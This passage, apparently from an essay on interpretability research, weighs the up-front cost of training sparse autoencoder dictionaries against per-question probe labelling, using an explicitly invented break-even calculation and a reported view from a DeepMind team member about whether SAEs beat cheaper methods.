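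**Equal cost.** A dictionary is expensive to train but cheap to reuse, whereas a probe needs new labels for every concept. As an invented example, suppose that training a dictionary and describing its atoms costs $20,000, and that each question then costs $50 to answer with the dictionary or $250 with a new set of labels. The dictionary breaks even after 20,000 / (250 − 50) = 100 questions. A comparison on a single task can understate the dictionary's value because it leaves out the savings from reuse. It can also overstate that value if the researchers download a free dictionary, because it then leaves out the cost of making one.

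A member of DeepMind's team raised the same concern in reply to Marks. He thought SAEs could still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but was unsure whether they were better than methods that don't need much work up front or that work without access to the model's internals. If a developer replaces its main model every few months, the number of questions its staff ask before the next replacement may matter more than a few points of accuracy.
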